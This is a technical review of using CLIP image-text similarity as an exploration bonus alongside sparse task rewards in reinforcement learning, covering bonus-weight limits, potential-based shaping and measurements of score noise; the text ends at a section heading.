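# Image-text similarity as an exploration bonus added to a sparse task reward

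## Sparse rewards, exploration bonuses and image-text similarity

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In many tasks the program is rewarded only when it succeeds, so until its first success it has nothing to learn from. One remedy is to add a second reward, available at every step, that gives a rough indication of progress. In recent years researchers have computed this reward with models such as CLIP, which have learned from captioned pictures how well an image and a text match. The program receives a small extra reward whenever the camera image comes closer to matching the written description of the task, such as "open the drawer".

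An image-text similarity bonus is attractive because its text takes only seconds to write. Hand-made rewards for the intermediate stages of a task usually take a great deal of manual trial and error, as Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, and they can still steer the learner towards inferior behaviour. But CLIP's scores are noisy, and a program that maximises reward collects a mistaken reward as readily as a sound one. It is unclear whether such a bonus speeds up the search for success while the original reward still defines success, and under what conditions the program maximises the bonus instead of completing the task.

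### Agents, returns and sparse rewards

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

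G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The agent's objective is to find a policy that maximizes the expected return.

The task reward comes from the environment and defines success. It is sparse when it is zero at almost every step and positive only on success. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version, which is 1 when a robot arm completes its task and 0 otherwise. Engineers like such rewards because they can specify the goal without specifying how to reach it.

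Sparse rewards are a problem because learning algorithms improve a policy by making the actions that led to higher returns more probable. If every episode returns zero, the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action over another, so the agent has to reach its first success by luck. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of 20 moves, with 4 choices at each move. An agent that chooses at random finds the sequence with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 × 10¹² attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, this takes 35 years on average, and each further move multiplies the time by four.

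Most real tasks are easier than this because many different sequences end in success, but some are nearly as hard. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must cross a room of platforms, ropes and ladders to reach a key before scoring any points, and falling or touching the patrolling skull is fatal. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports a run of A3C, a standard algorithm at the time, on this game. After more than 200 million frames, the agent still consistently scored 0, and the actions it had settled on tended to kill it almost immediately.

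### Bonuses for novelty

A bonus is any reward that a designer adds to the task reward to help learning. The older kind of exploration bonus, the novelty bonus, does not depend on the task. It rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has seen before. The theory is that an agent that keeps reaching unfamiliar states will eventually succeed at the task by chance.

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) builds on two well-known exploration bonuses, Never Give Up and Random Network Distillation. Never Give Up stores each state of the current episode as a vector (a list of numbers), and the bonus for a new state grows with the distance between its vector and the nearest stored ones. In Random Network Distillation, the bonus is the error of a network trained to reproduce the output of another network, whose random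 weights are fixed. The error is large on unfamiliar images and shrinks on images that appear often in training, so it serves as a rough inverse count of visits. With either method, the agent maximises the task reward plus a weighted bonus.

Novelty is a poor guide to exploration when an environment has many new sights but few useful ones. Tam and colleagues observe that in a three-dimensional room, the same furniture can yield quite different visual features from another angle, so an agent can earn a novelty bonus just by looking around. In the standard example, a television shows random static that never repeats, and a novelty-seeking agent can keep watching it forever. A bonus tied to a description of the task should make the agent less easily distracted, because static does not look much like what the task describes, such as an open drawer.

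### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images or video together with text. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

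Radford and colleagues trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the program computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives N similarities for true pairs and N² − N for mismatches. With N = 32,768, a single batch contains more than a billion mismatches. For each image, the program divides the similarities by a learned constant called the temperature and converts them into probabilities that each of the N texts is the true match. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true text. The program then does the same for each text, with probabilities over the N images, and averages the two losses. Each update pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, which is why the method is called contrastive.

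The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If u is the vector for the task description and vₜ the vector for the camera image at step t, then

r_VLM = (u · vₜ) / (‖u‖ ‖vₜ‖)

where the numerator is the dot product and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. The result lies between −1 and 1. The description stays the same throughout an episode, so the program computes u once, and each new step costs one pass through the image encoder.

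An image-text model is trained to pick out a picture's caption from thousands of unrelated captions. To do this, it has to learn a good deal about objects and scenes, which may help it score images from a robot's camera. But a model can do this task very well without registering whether a drawer is open two centimetres or five, and an agent learning to open drawers needs the score to reflect that difference. The score also depends on a single image, so it contains no information about how the scene came to look as it does.

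### Adding the similarity to the task reward

The combined reward at each step is

r = r_task + ρ · r_VLM

where ρ, the bonus weight, sets the exchange rate between the two. Fu and colleagues use ρ = 0.05 for tasks in which success pays 1. That looks modest, but the bonus arrives at every step and success usually arrives once. Suppose that some useless posture scores 0.1 higher in similarity than the successful route does, and that the agent can hold it for 200 steps. Leaving discounting aside, the posture earns 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 more in bonus, which cancels the whole reward for success.

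In practice, researchers find a workable weight by trying several. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) describes a search over weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for agents in the video game Minecraft, where success earned a reward of 100 and a model that compares video with text supplied the bonus. A weight of 0.1 did best in five of six experiments, which covered two tasks and three versions of the model. Other systems need their own search because their task rewards and similarity scores have different scales. Each value tried requires more training runs, which offset some of any interaction the bonus saves.

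### Three uses of the signal, and similarity as the only reward

The formula above adds the similarity to the task reward for the whole of training. This requires the task reward to be available from the beginning, and the two rewards compete throughout.

The signal can also be used for pretraining, before the agent learns from the task reward. In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a policy to maximise VLM-based rewards, then adapt it to a particular task by maximising the task reward. A misleading similarity score can still teach the agent bad habits during pretraining, but it no longer rewards them during adaptation.

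Tam and colleagues use the vision-language model differently, to measure novelty. They keep the novelty bonus but compute it from the vectors of a pretrained encoder such as CLIP's. The bonus depends on how far the current image is from earlier images in that vector space, and not on the task description. Language matters only because the encoder was trained with captions. People describe a bed as a bed from any angle, so two views of the same bed should have similar vectors, and the agent gains little by walking around it.

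Using similarity as an exploration bonus differs from using it as the only reward. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to compute the reward for tasks that had no reward function. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, each from a single sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". In this setup the score defines the goal, so if the score is wrong, the agent learns the wrong task and there is no other reward to correct it. A person had to watch the humanoid's episodes to find out whether it was kneeling. A task reward, when one exists, reinforces real success during training and independently measures whether the bonus helped.

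### Where the idea came from

Language-based bonuses predate CLIP. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". They collected 6,870 descriptions of short clips of human play and trained a network to predict whether a description matched a stretch of actions. The network represented the actions by the fraction of time spent on each and did not use the screen image, so an agent that often jumped and went left scored well on the instruction above. The bonus was based on changes in that score, a form known as potential-based shaping.

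Goyal and colleagues compared agents with and without this bonus on 15 tasks, each of which gave a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed position. After 500,000 steps, agents with the bonus had completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 for those with the task reward alone. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one and no different on three. This is evidence that a crude signal from language can help when added to a sparse reward, but the network that produced the signal had been trained on the same game the agents played, though on different rooms. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) later extended the network in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and reported more frequent success than with the original on 15 tasks from the same game.

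CLIP offered a possible way to avoid collecting such game-specific data. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tested whether similarity in a pretrained model could be used to specify a robot's task. The user gave the goal as a photograph, a sketch or a sentence, and the program ranked frames from recorded robot attempts by their similarity to it. In one test in a simulated kitchen, with a goal image from the same kitchen, 90.8% of CLIP's 25 top-ranked frames showed the goal achieved. With goal images from the internet, the figure was 60.7%. With a sentence, it was 9.8%, slightly below the 11.4% expected from choosing frames at random.

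In a more encouraging experiment from the same paper, an agent learned from a fixed set of recordings, with similarity in place of a reward. It reached 90.8% of an expert's return, compared with 80.7% for an agent that only imitated the recordings. But the goals in this experiment were also internet images, so the evidence in favour of CLIP came mostly from comparing images with other images, whereas the bonus in the combined reward compares an image with a sentence.

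*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) went back to training on the domain itself, in this case Minecraft. Its model, MineCLIP, learned to match short video snippets with text from narrated YouTube videos of the game. With MineCLIP as a learned reward, agents milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes, though results varied very widely across three independent training runs. Agents with only the sparse reward never succeeded. Off-the-shelf CLIP produced no successes on any of the eight tasks whose outcome the game could verify. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) then combined MineCLIP with a reward of 1 for obtaining the target item. Its bonus already differs considerably from the raw score, because it is a smoothed average minus a fixed threshold and is given only when the score reaches a new high for the episode.

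Later papers often credit the sum of task reward and similarity to a different source. Fu and colleagues attribute it to Rocamonde and colleagues, among others, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat the attribution in *MARVL*. The original paper does not support this. Rocamonde and colleagues call their method a "drop-in replacement" for the reward signal, and their algorithm stores the CLIP score alone as the reward for each step. An appendix mentions a penalty for dropping the pole in CartPole, a simple balancing problem, and a positive reward for reaching the goal in a similar problem with a car. That sentence is ambiguous, but it probably describes the environments' own rewards, which the experimenters used for evaluation. Fu and colleagues themselves describe the method, one of their baselines, as using similarity without the task reward.

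The humanoid's success at kneeling shows that a large CLIP model can sometimes replace a missing task reward. Because that training used no task reward, the result is not evidence that image-text similarity speeds up exploration when a task reward is present.

### The test environments

Most of the experiments take place in a handful of simulators and games.

- Meta-World is a collection of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or closing a window. It supplies detailed hand-written rewards, which experimenters replace with a single payment on success when they want a sparse task.
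- RLBench offers about a hundred tasks for a simulated arm with several cameras, each with written descriptions, and pays only on completion by default.
- ManiSkill is a family of simulated manipulation tasks in which the objects vary in shape, so that a policy has to cope with, for instance, more than one design of cabinet.
- Franka Kitchen places a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, where it opens the microwave, turns burner knobs and moves cabinet doors. It is the kitchen in which Cui and colleagues ran their tests.
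- MiniGrid consists of small two-dimensional grid worlds with keys, doors and coloured objects, drawn so simply that they resemble few photographs. The agent usually sees only the squares near it and earns a reward at the goal.
- Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, each of which pays once per episode.
- *Montezuma's Revenge* is the Atari game of keys, skulls and ladders in which A3C scored nothing. Its first level alone has 24 rooms.

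## What can be proved about adding a bonus

In the earlier example, a useless posture that scored slightly too high for 200 steps cancelled the whole reward for success. The same arithmetic gives a general limit on the bonus weight. Above that limit, the best policy leaves the task unfinished. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score instead of the score itself, has no such limit. Neither result establishes how fast an agent learns, and the theory of learning speed depends on much more doubtful assumptions.

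### The limit on the bonus weight

Suppose that a robot arm is one step from completing its task, and that the camera image in its present posture has similarity b to the description. Success pays R and ends the episode. Every step, including the last, also pays ρb. If the arm completes the task now, it earns

ρb + R

If it hovers, holding the posture for ever, it earns

ρb + γρb + γ²ρb + … = ρb / (1 − γ)

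Hovering earns more when

ρ > (1 − γ)R / (γb)

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and b = 0.25, the limit is 0.01/0.2475, or about 0.040. Fu and colleagues use a weight of 0.05, which would exceed this limit on a task with these values. Above the limit, hovering is the optimal policy for the combined reward, so a better learning algorithm will learn to hover more reliably.

In this formula, b is the whole similarity rather than the difference in similarity between a good posture and a bad one, because an agent that ends the episode gives up all later bonuses. A model that returned 0.25 for every image would produce the same limit, even though its output would contain no information.

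The limit depends heavily on what happens after success. If the episode continues and pays R at every step, completing the task is worth R/(1 − γ) instead of R, and the agent also goes on collecting the similarity of the finished scene, b_g. Hovering then earns more only when

ρ > R / (γ(b − b_g))

Even if the finished scene scores zero, this limit is 100 times the earlier one. If the finished scene scores at least as high as the hovering posture, no positive weight makes hovering better. The table gives the limit under several assumptions, all with γ = 0.99, R = 1 and b = 0.25.

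| After success | Further assumption | Limit on ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends | Hovering can last for ever | 0.040 |
| Episode ends | Hovering can last 200 more steps | 0.047 |
| Episode ends | Success is 50 steps away, with no bonus on the way | 0.024 |
| Episode continues, R at every step | Finished scene has similarity 0 | 4.0 |
| Episode continues, R at every step | Finished scene has similarity 0.25 or more | none |

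In an intermediate design, the agent receives R once, on success, and the episode continues. The agent can then collect R and go back to hovering, so it loses only the bonus it would have earned during the detour. If the detour takes ten steps, the agent does better to skip the task only if ρ exceeds 0.4. Two experiments with the same weight and similarity model can therefore give different results just because only one simulator ends the episode on success.

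The limits also depend on the discount. At γ = 0.999, the first limit in the table falls to 0.004. Engineers choose a discount close to 1 so that a distant success still has some value at the start of the episode, but this also makes a long stretch of hovering more valuable.

A weight below the limit makes success worth more than hovering, but it does not guarantee that the agent will succeed, because the agent may have tried only hovering. Until its first success, the agent has no evidence that R exists, so the policy that collects the most similarity is the best it has found, however small ρ is.

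### Paying for changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a way to add a bonus without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, a score for how promising each state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For an image-text bonus, Φ could be the similarity multiplied by a weight. The agent gains reward when the similarity rises and loses reward when it falls.

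The shortest proof, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out for episodes of finite length, adds up the bonuses along the way. For an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. If the potential of the last state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds for an episode that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, because γᴺ then goes to zero. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, and neither does the optimal policy.

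Suppose the hovering arm's posture has potential Φ = 0.9 and the goal has potential zero. Each step of hovering now gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, and the last step to the goal gives 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The discounted rewards from hovering forever sum to −0.009/0.01 = −0.9, so success is better by exactly 1, the task reward.

The value 0.9 is the cap that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) places on a potential learned from a VLM's judgements. Their earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), gives the reason for a cap below R. With Φ = 1.2, the last step would give a reward of −0.2. Success would still be the best policy, since hovering for ever would give a return of −1.2, but if an agent started with value estimates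 of zero, its first success would yield less than it had estimated.

A bonus that rewards progress but does not penalize retreat lacks this balance. In the best-known case, from 1998, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for riding towards its destination and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues traced several such failures to bonuses that were not differences of potentials.

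Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may produce a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Not every plain bonus is harmful, because the designer may have such knowledge. The limit in the previous section depends on the discount, the reward for success and the highest similarity an idle agent can hold, and a bonus weight below that limit leaves success the better choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised all the changes to the reward that keep the optimal policies of a given task.

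### Final states and changing potentials

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ shows why with an example in which the agent can move from one state to either of two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. Shaping changes these rewards to 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any discount factor γ above 10/99 the agent does better to enter the state with reward 0. Setting both final potentials to zero fixes this. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping bonus on the final step, but that does not help, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

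Reaching a time limit also counts as an ending. If an episode stops after 500 steps, its final state must have zero potential in that episode, but can keep its usual potential in others. An arm that hovers at 0.9 until the time limit therefore loses its remaining potential on the last step, and its total is again −0.9.

The condition also explains the limit on ρ. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that a constant reward c at every step is equivalent to potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. A constant bonus is therefore harmless in a task that never ends, but in a task that ends on success it amounts to shaping with a nonzero final potential. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 0.25, c is 0.0125 and the potential is −1.25. For an agent that succeeds on its next step, the leftover term is γ × (−1.25), or about −1.24, which outweighs the reward of 1.

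Early proofs assumed that a state's potential stays the same throughout training. This is inconvenient for learned potentials, which researchers often want to update as new images come in. Devlin and Kudenko removed the assumption in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012). The potentials still cancel in the sum if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one added when it entered, even if the potential function later changes.

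### What the guarantee leaves open

The invariance theorem applies only to the optimal policy. A training run stops after a fixed number of steps, usually with a suboptimal policy, and the theorem does not guarantee that this policy is as good as one trained without the bonus.

Because the sum telescopes, every continuation from a state s that fails to reach the goal has the same total shaped return, −Φ(s), whether or not the agent brought its gripper to the handle. An algorithm that compares only complete returns therefore learns nothing from the potential before its first success. The potential can guide algorithms that update at each step from their own estimates of future return, but only while those estimates are still wrong.

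Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate by a fraction α of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives the shaping bonus. The other receives no bonus, but all its estimates start higher by Φ(s). If Q stands for the first learner's estimates, the second learner's error is

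r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)] = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the first learner's error with the bonus included. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates for ever. They also choose actions with identical probabilities, provided that the choice depends only on differences between the estimates for one state, as it does in most common methods. According to Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper, this equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, although the optimal policy is still safe.

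A fixed potential is thus an initial guess at each state's value, which experience gradually overwrites. The engineer could enter these guesses directly into a table of estimates, but setting a neural network's initial estimates is harder, so the bonus remains useful.

Shaping can fail to help even when the potential is the true optimal value of each state. Müller and Kudenko tested this with Q-learning on a 25-by-25 grid that had a reward only at the far corner. With this potential, the shaped reward is exactly zero for correct moves and negative for wrong ones. When all estimates started at 1, every move the agent tried ended up looking worse than the untried ones, so it kept switching. When they started at −1, almost any move it tried ended up looking better than the untried ones, so it repeated whatever it had tried first. Neither version converged within 100,000 steps. When the estimates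 started at zero, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to perform steadily, and shifting the starting value by 0.01 fixed this.

Small steps cause another difficulty. A rise of δ in the potential earns a positive bonus only if

δ > (1 − γ)Φ(s) / γ

At Φ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this means a rise of more than 0.009 in a single step. Suppose an arm moves steadily towards its goal over 200 steps and its potential rises evenly from 0 to 0.9, or 0.0045 per step. Once the potential passes about 0.45, halfway along, every correct step earns a negative bonus. Standing still earns an even lower bonus, so the bonus still ranks the two actions correctly, but an untried action looks better than either to a learner whose estimates start at zero. Müller and Kudenko's inequality implies that positive potentials cause this problem mainly later in an episode, where the potential is high, although they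 write that it occurs mainly at the beginning, where the potential is low.

One proposed fix is to add a constant to the potential of every state that does not end the episode, which shifts all shaped rewards except those for final steps. A suitable constant removes the mismatch with the starting estimates. It can also make every ending, including the goal, look attractive or bad, so the proposal comes with a warning about tasks where episodes are short or where it matters which final state the agent reaches.

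Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where shaping did not help. A simulated arm had to reach a point and received a reward of −1 for every step away from it. The potential was based on 100 times the remaining distance. Across 30 seeds, SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, performed poorly with and without shaping, while their own method soon reached the best possible performance using the same distance information. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tuned its additional settings for each environment. They also suggest that the change in reward scale, to which SAC is sensitive, made shaping less effective, so a smaller potential might have done better.

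### Subgoals and random walks

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to prove that bonuses for correct subgoals speed up learning and that, with such bonuses, false positives do more damage than false negatives.

One argument for subgoals treats learning under a sparse reward as a random walk. As long as every return is zero, the policy network's parameters, a long list of numbers, drift at random. After T random steps of length 1, the expected squared distance from the start is T, so drifting a distance D takes about D² steps. If instructions divide the distance into shorter stretches, with a reward at the end of each, the time is the sum of the squares of their lengths, which is smaller than the square of the total distance. A single walk over a distance of 100 takes about 10,000 steps, while ten walks over a distance of 10 take about 100 steps each, or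 1,000 in total. The saving is largest when the stretches are equal, which divides the time by the number of stretches.

The calculation gives the time a random walk needs to drift a certain distance in any direction, but the agent has to reach parameters that solve the task. In a space with very many dimensions, a random walk that has drifted the right distance will almost never be near one particular point. Intermediate rewards may still help, perhaps by more than this factor, but the calculation does not prove the factor.

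Huang and colleagues also assume that the subgoals lie roughly on a straight line to the solution in parameter space. The derivation uses a corrected bonus that is zero until an instruction is complete. Raw image-text similarity is positive nearly everywhere, so the argument does not apply to it without further work.

### The argument about false positives

For the comparison of errors, Huang and colleagues borrow the framework of Cheng and colleagues, heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, or HuRL. In HuRL the agent has a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the best return obtainable from state s. A mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1 determines how far the agent relies on it. The agent solves a changed task with reward and discount

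r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and γ̃ = λγ

At λ = 1, HuRL leaves the original task unchanged. At λ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and uses the heuristic in place of all later rewards. In between, it plans over a shorter horizon, which makes learning easier, and uses the heuristic in place of rewards beyond that horizon. HuRL is equivalent to potential-based shaping combined with a smaller discount factor.

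Cheng and colleagues split the shortfall of a learned policy into two parts. The regret is the agent's failure to solve the changed task, and the bias comes from having changed the task. They prove that

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ(U + O)

U adds up how far h falls below the true optimal value along the best policy's path. O adds up how far h rises above the best return in the changed task, along the agent's own path. Both sums discount later states. A heuristic is "improvable" if, in every state, looking one step ahead gives a value at least as high as the one the heuristic assigns. For such a heuristic, O is never positive, and only U is left.

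Huang and colleagues apply this to VLM rewards, where a false positive makes the agent seem nearer to success than it is. With γ = 0.99, a state that looks 10 steps from the goal but is 60 steps away gets a heuristic value of 0.90, while its true value is 0.55. One such overestimate is enough to break the condition for an improvable heuristic, and O can then become positive. The problem may also compound, because overestimates can lead the policy to visit more overrated states. The paper concludes that a false negative preserves the bound because it lowers the heuristic.

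The claim that false negatives leave the bound intact does not hold in general, but the concern about feedback is reasonable. An underestimate in U matters only on the best policy's route, while an overestimate can matter anywhere the agent might go, and a reward-maximising agent will tend to end up where the errors are largest.

U grows as the heuristic falls, so underestimates along the right route raise the bound directly. They can also break the condition for an improvable heuristic. Suppose state A is two steps from success and state B is one step from it, with true values of 0.99 and 1. The model scores A correctly but gives B a score of 0. The agent can move on or stand still at A, and λ is 0.5. Standing still gives a reward of 0.490 a step, which adds up to 0.970 under the lower discount factor. Moving to B earns nothing until success one step later, for a total of 0.495. The agent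 therefore stays at A for ever because of a single false negative, even though there are no false positives. If the model had scored B correctly, moving on would have earned a total of 0.990, more than standing still.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells, where a small reward lies to the left and the best policy goes right, accepting a penalty on the way. When they used the true returns of a short-sighted policy as the heuristic, with λ = 0.5, the agent failed to learn the best policy, even though those returns can never exceed the optimal returns. A heuristic from a random policy had lower values at the starting cell and worked well, because it rose and fell in the same places as the optimal value.

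The most direct objection comes from another of their theorems, which shows that adding a constant to h everywhere changes neither the bias nor the regret. If a heuristic is right along the successful route and 0.2 too high everywhere else, subtracting 0.2 everywhere makes it 0.2 too low along the route and right everywhere else. False negatives have replaced all the false positives, but the bias is unchanged. The harm comes from differences in error between states, not from the sign of the error, which depends on where one puts the zero.

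The construction also has problems. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues define the heuristic as the true optimal value multiplied by a factor A, which measures how well the agent has followed the instructions so far. They state that A lies between 0 and 1, so this heuristic can never exceed the true value, and false positives in their sense cannot occur. But A is a ratio of the agent's scores to an expert's, and it would exceed 1 if the model scored a wrong attempt above the expert's. The stated range therefore excludes the error they want to study. They give no finite bound for overestimates in general, only a sketch of how errors might accumulate.

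A higher upper bound is also weak evidence of slower learning, because the bounds here are loose and the actual bias may be far below them. Cheng and colleagues show that if h is within ε of the optimal value everywhere, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, this is about 2,550ε, so an error of 0.001 would permit a bias of 2.55 in a task whose total reward is 1. Huang and colleagues do not analyze the regret, which reflects how quickly the agent learns to solve the changed task.

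### Whether the argument covers a plain bonus

The training procedure in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* adds the scaled similarity to the task reward but, unlike HuRL, keeps the original discount. HuRL's lower discount limits how much the heuristic reward can accumulate. With λ = 0.5, an arm hovering at h = 0.9 receives 0.4455 a step. At HuRL's discount of 0.495 this adds up to 0.88, less than the reward of 1 it could get by succeeding on the next step. At the original discount of 0.99 it adds up to nearly 45. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues prevent endless hovering by limiting how much similarity reward one instruction can give in an episode, but the theorem includes neither this limit nor the unchanged discount, so it does not cover a plainly added bonus.

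For a plain bonus, the limit on ρ gives a simpler reason to worry about false positives. If the model misses every sign of progress, the bonus is always zero and the agent faces the original sparse task. If the model overrates one posture that the agent can hold, the bonus may exceed the total task reward. However, the damage depends on the highest score the agent can hold without finishing, not on the number of errors of each kind, so a correct score for a half-completed task can keep the agent from finishing just as a mistaken one can.

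Huang and colleagues count any positive reward for an unfulfilled instruction as a false positive. This definition includes the partial bonus a gripper earns for reaching the drawer handle, although such partial credit is the reason for using a graded bonus. They acknowledge that rewarding partly correct behaviour may help exploration and ask only that the reward be conservative. Their better evidence comes from experiments in which false positives, injected into an otherwise accurate reward, did more harm than false negatives.

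With potential-based shaping, the comparison can even be reversed. A fixed potential acts as a set of starting estimates, so the agent visits states whose estimates are too high and corrects them, but may never visit states whose estimates are too low. Wiewiora notes that when estimates start too low, Q-learning can take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal, whereas with optimistic estimates in a deterministic environment it takes only polynomial time. Grześ explains that some algorithms with formal guarantees on exploration require a potential that never falls below the true value, which is close to the opposite of what HuRL requires. Polynomial time can still be long. On Müller and Kudenko's grid, the optimistic learner whose estimates started at 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

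## Measurements of how well similarity tracks progress

A plain bonus is risky when the agent can keep a high score without finishing the task, and a shaping bonus gives useful guidance only if the score rises as the agent nears success. Researchers can partly test for these problems without training an agent by recording a robot completing a task, computing the similarity for each frame, and comparing the scores with the robot's actual progress.

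### Scores along successful episodes

Fu and colleagues scored each frame of a Meta-World episode in which an expert policy presses a button from above. They used LIV, a vision-language model built for robot control, to compare the frames with the text "press a button from the top", and plotted the scores alongside the gripper's distance to its goal. Ideally, the score would rise as the distance shrank. The curve reflected some aspects of the task but matched the robot's progress poorly. They call such rewards "fuzzy", meaning the rewards capture the coarse content of a scene but get details wrong.

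Zhou and colleagues plotted raw CLIP similarity along expert episodes and found that it often fell as the agent approached the goal. In an expert episode of the same task, it oscillated and sometimes dropped as the gripper neared the button. A drop near the goal does more harm than one at the start because a pose just short of success may then score higher than the finished scene, which gives the agent a reason to hover there.

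*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* compares R3M, InternVideo and ZeST (the CLIP-based score of Cui and colleagues) on expert episodes from RLBench. All three scores were very noisy, and none rose smoothly over an episode. Adeniji and colleagues judged R3M's score to be the best aligned with progress, but still too unreliable to serve as a task reward. R3M's better alignment fits the way it learns. Its score depends on the first frame of the episode as well as the current one, and it was trained on first-person videos of everyday tasks to give scores that increase over the course of a video, whereas CLIP's training doesn't involve order in time.

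Training on the task can improve the curve. Fu and colleagues added two small networks to LIV and trained them to rank later frames of successful episodes above earlier ones. Along the same expert button press, the adjusted score was generally higher nearer the goal. The networks were trained to produce nearly this pattern, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of frames. Zhou and colleagues plotted the adjusted score on their own button-press episode and found it imperfect and negative throughout. The two plots need not agree, because the added networks learn from the data of a particular training run.

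Zhou and colleagues treat the negative values as a sign that images and text are badly aligned. For a plain bonus, though, negative scores are safer than positive ones in one respect. If success ends the episode, each step of hovering slightly reduces the agent's total reward, so the agent can never earn more by hovering than by finishing. Guidance depends on whether the score rises with progress, and the two groups disagree on whether it does.

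Noise is especially troublesome for potential-based shaping, which depends on the change in score at each step. If the score fluctuates by a few hundredths from frame to frame, correct steps will receive positive or negative bonuses almost at random, even if the score rises over the whole episode.

### The effect of the camera

Some of the variation in similarity comes from the camera's viewpoint. Zhou and colleagues took images of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints and projected their CLIP vectors onto a plane. The images clustered by viewpoint, not by task. When they compared the images with the five tasks' instructions, the images were only slightly more similar to their own task's instruction than to the others.

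In a third test, the camera switched at random every five steps along an expert episode, and the raw score fluctuated drastically. Fine-tuning the image encoder on 500 images to separate the scene from the viewpoint kept the score consistent through the switches.

Most simulated experiments use one fixed camera, so an agent usually can't raise its score by changing the view. The result matters more for a wrist-mounted camera, or for a real camera that someone might bump. It also suggests why progress is hard to see in the scores. If viewpoint accounts for most of the difference between image vectors, opening a drawer by a few centimetres will hardly change the vector.

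These curves come from a small number of episodes. Each group was also introducing a method meant to handle noisy scores, so it had reason to show clear examples of the problem. Still, the three groups used different models and two simulators, and none found an off-the-shelf score that rose steadily.

### Frames at known stages of completion

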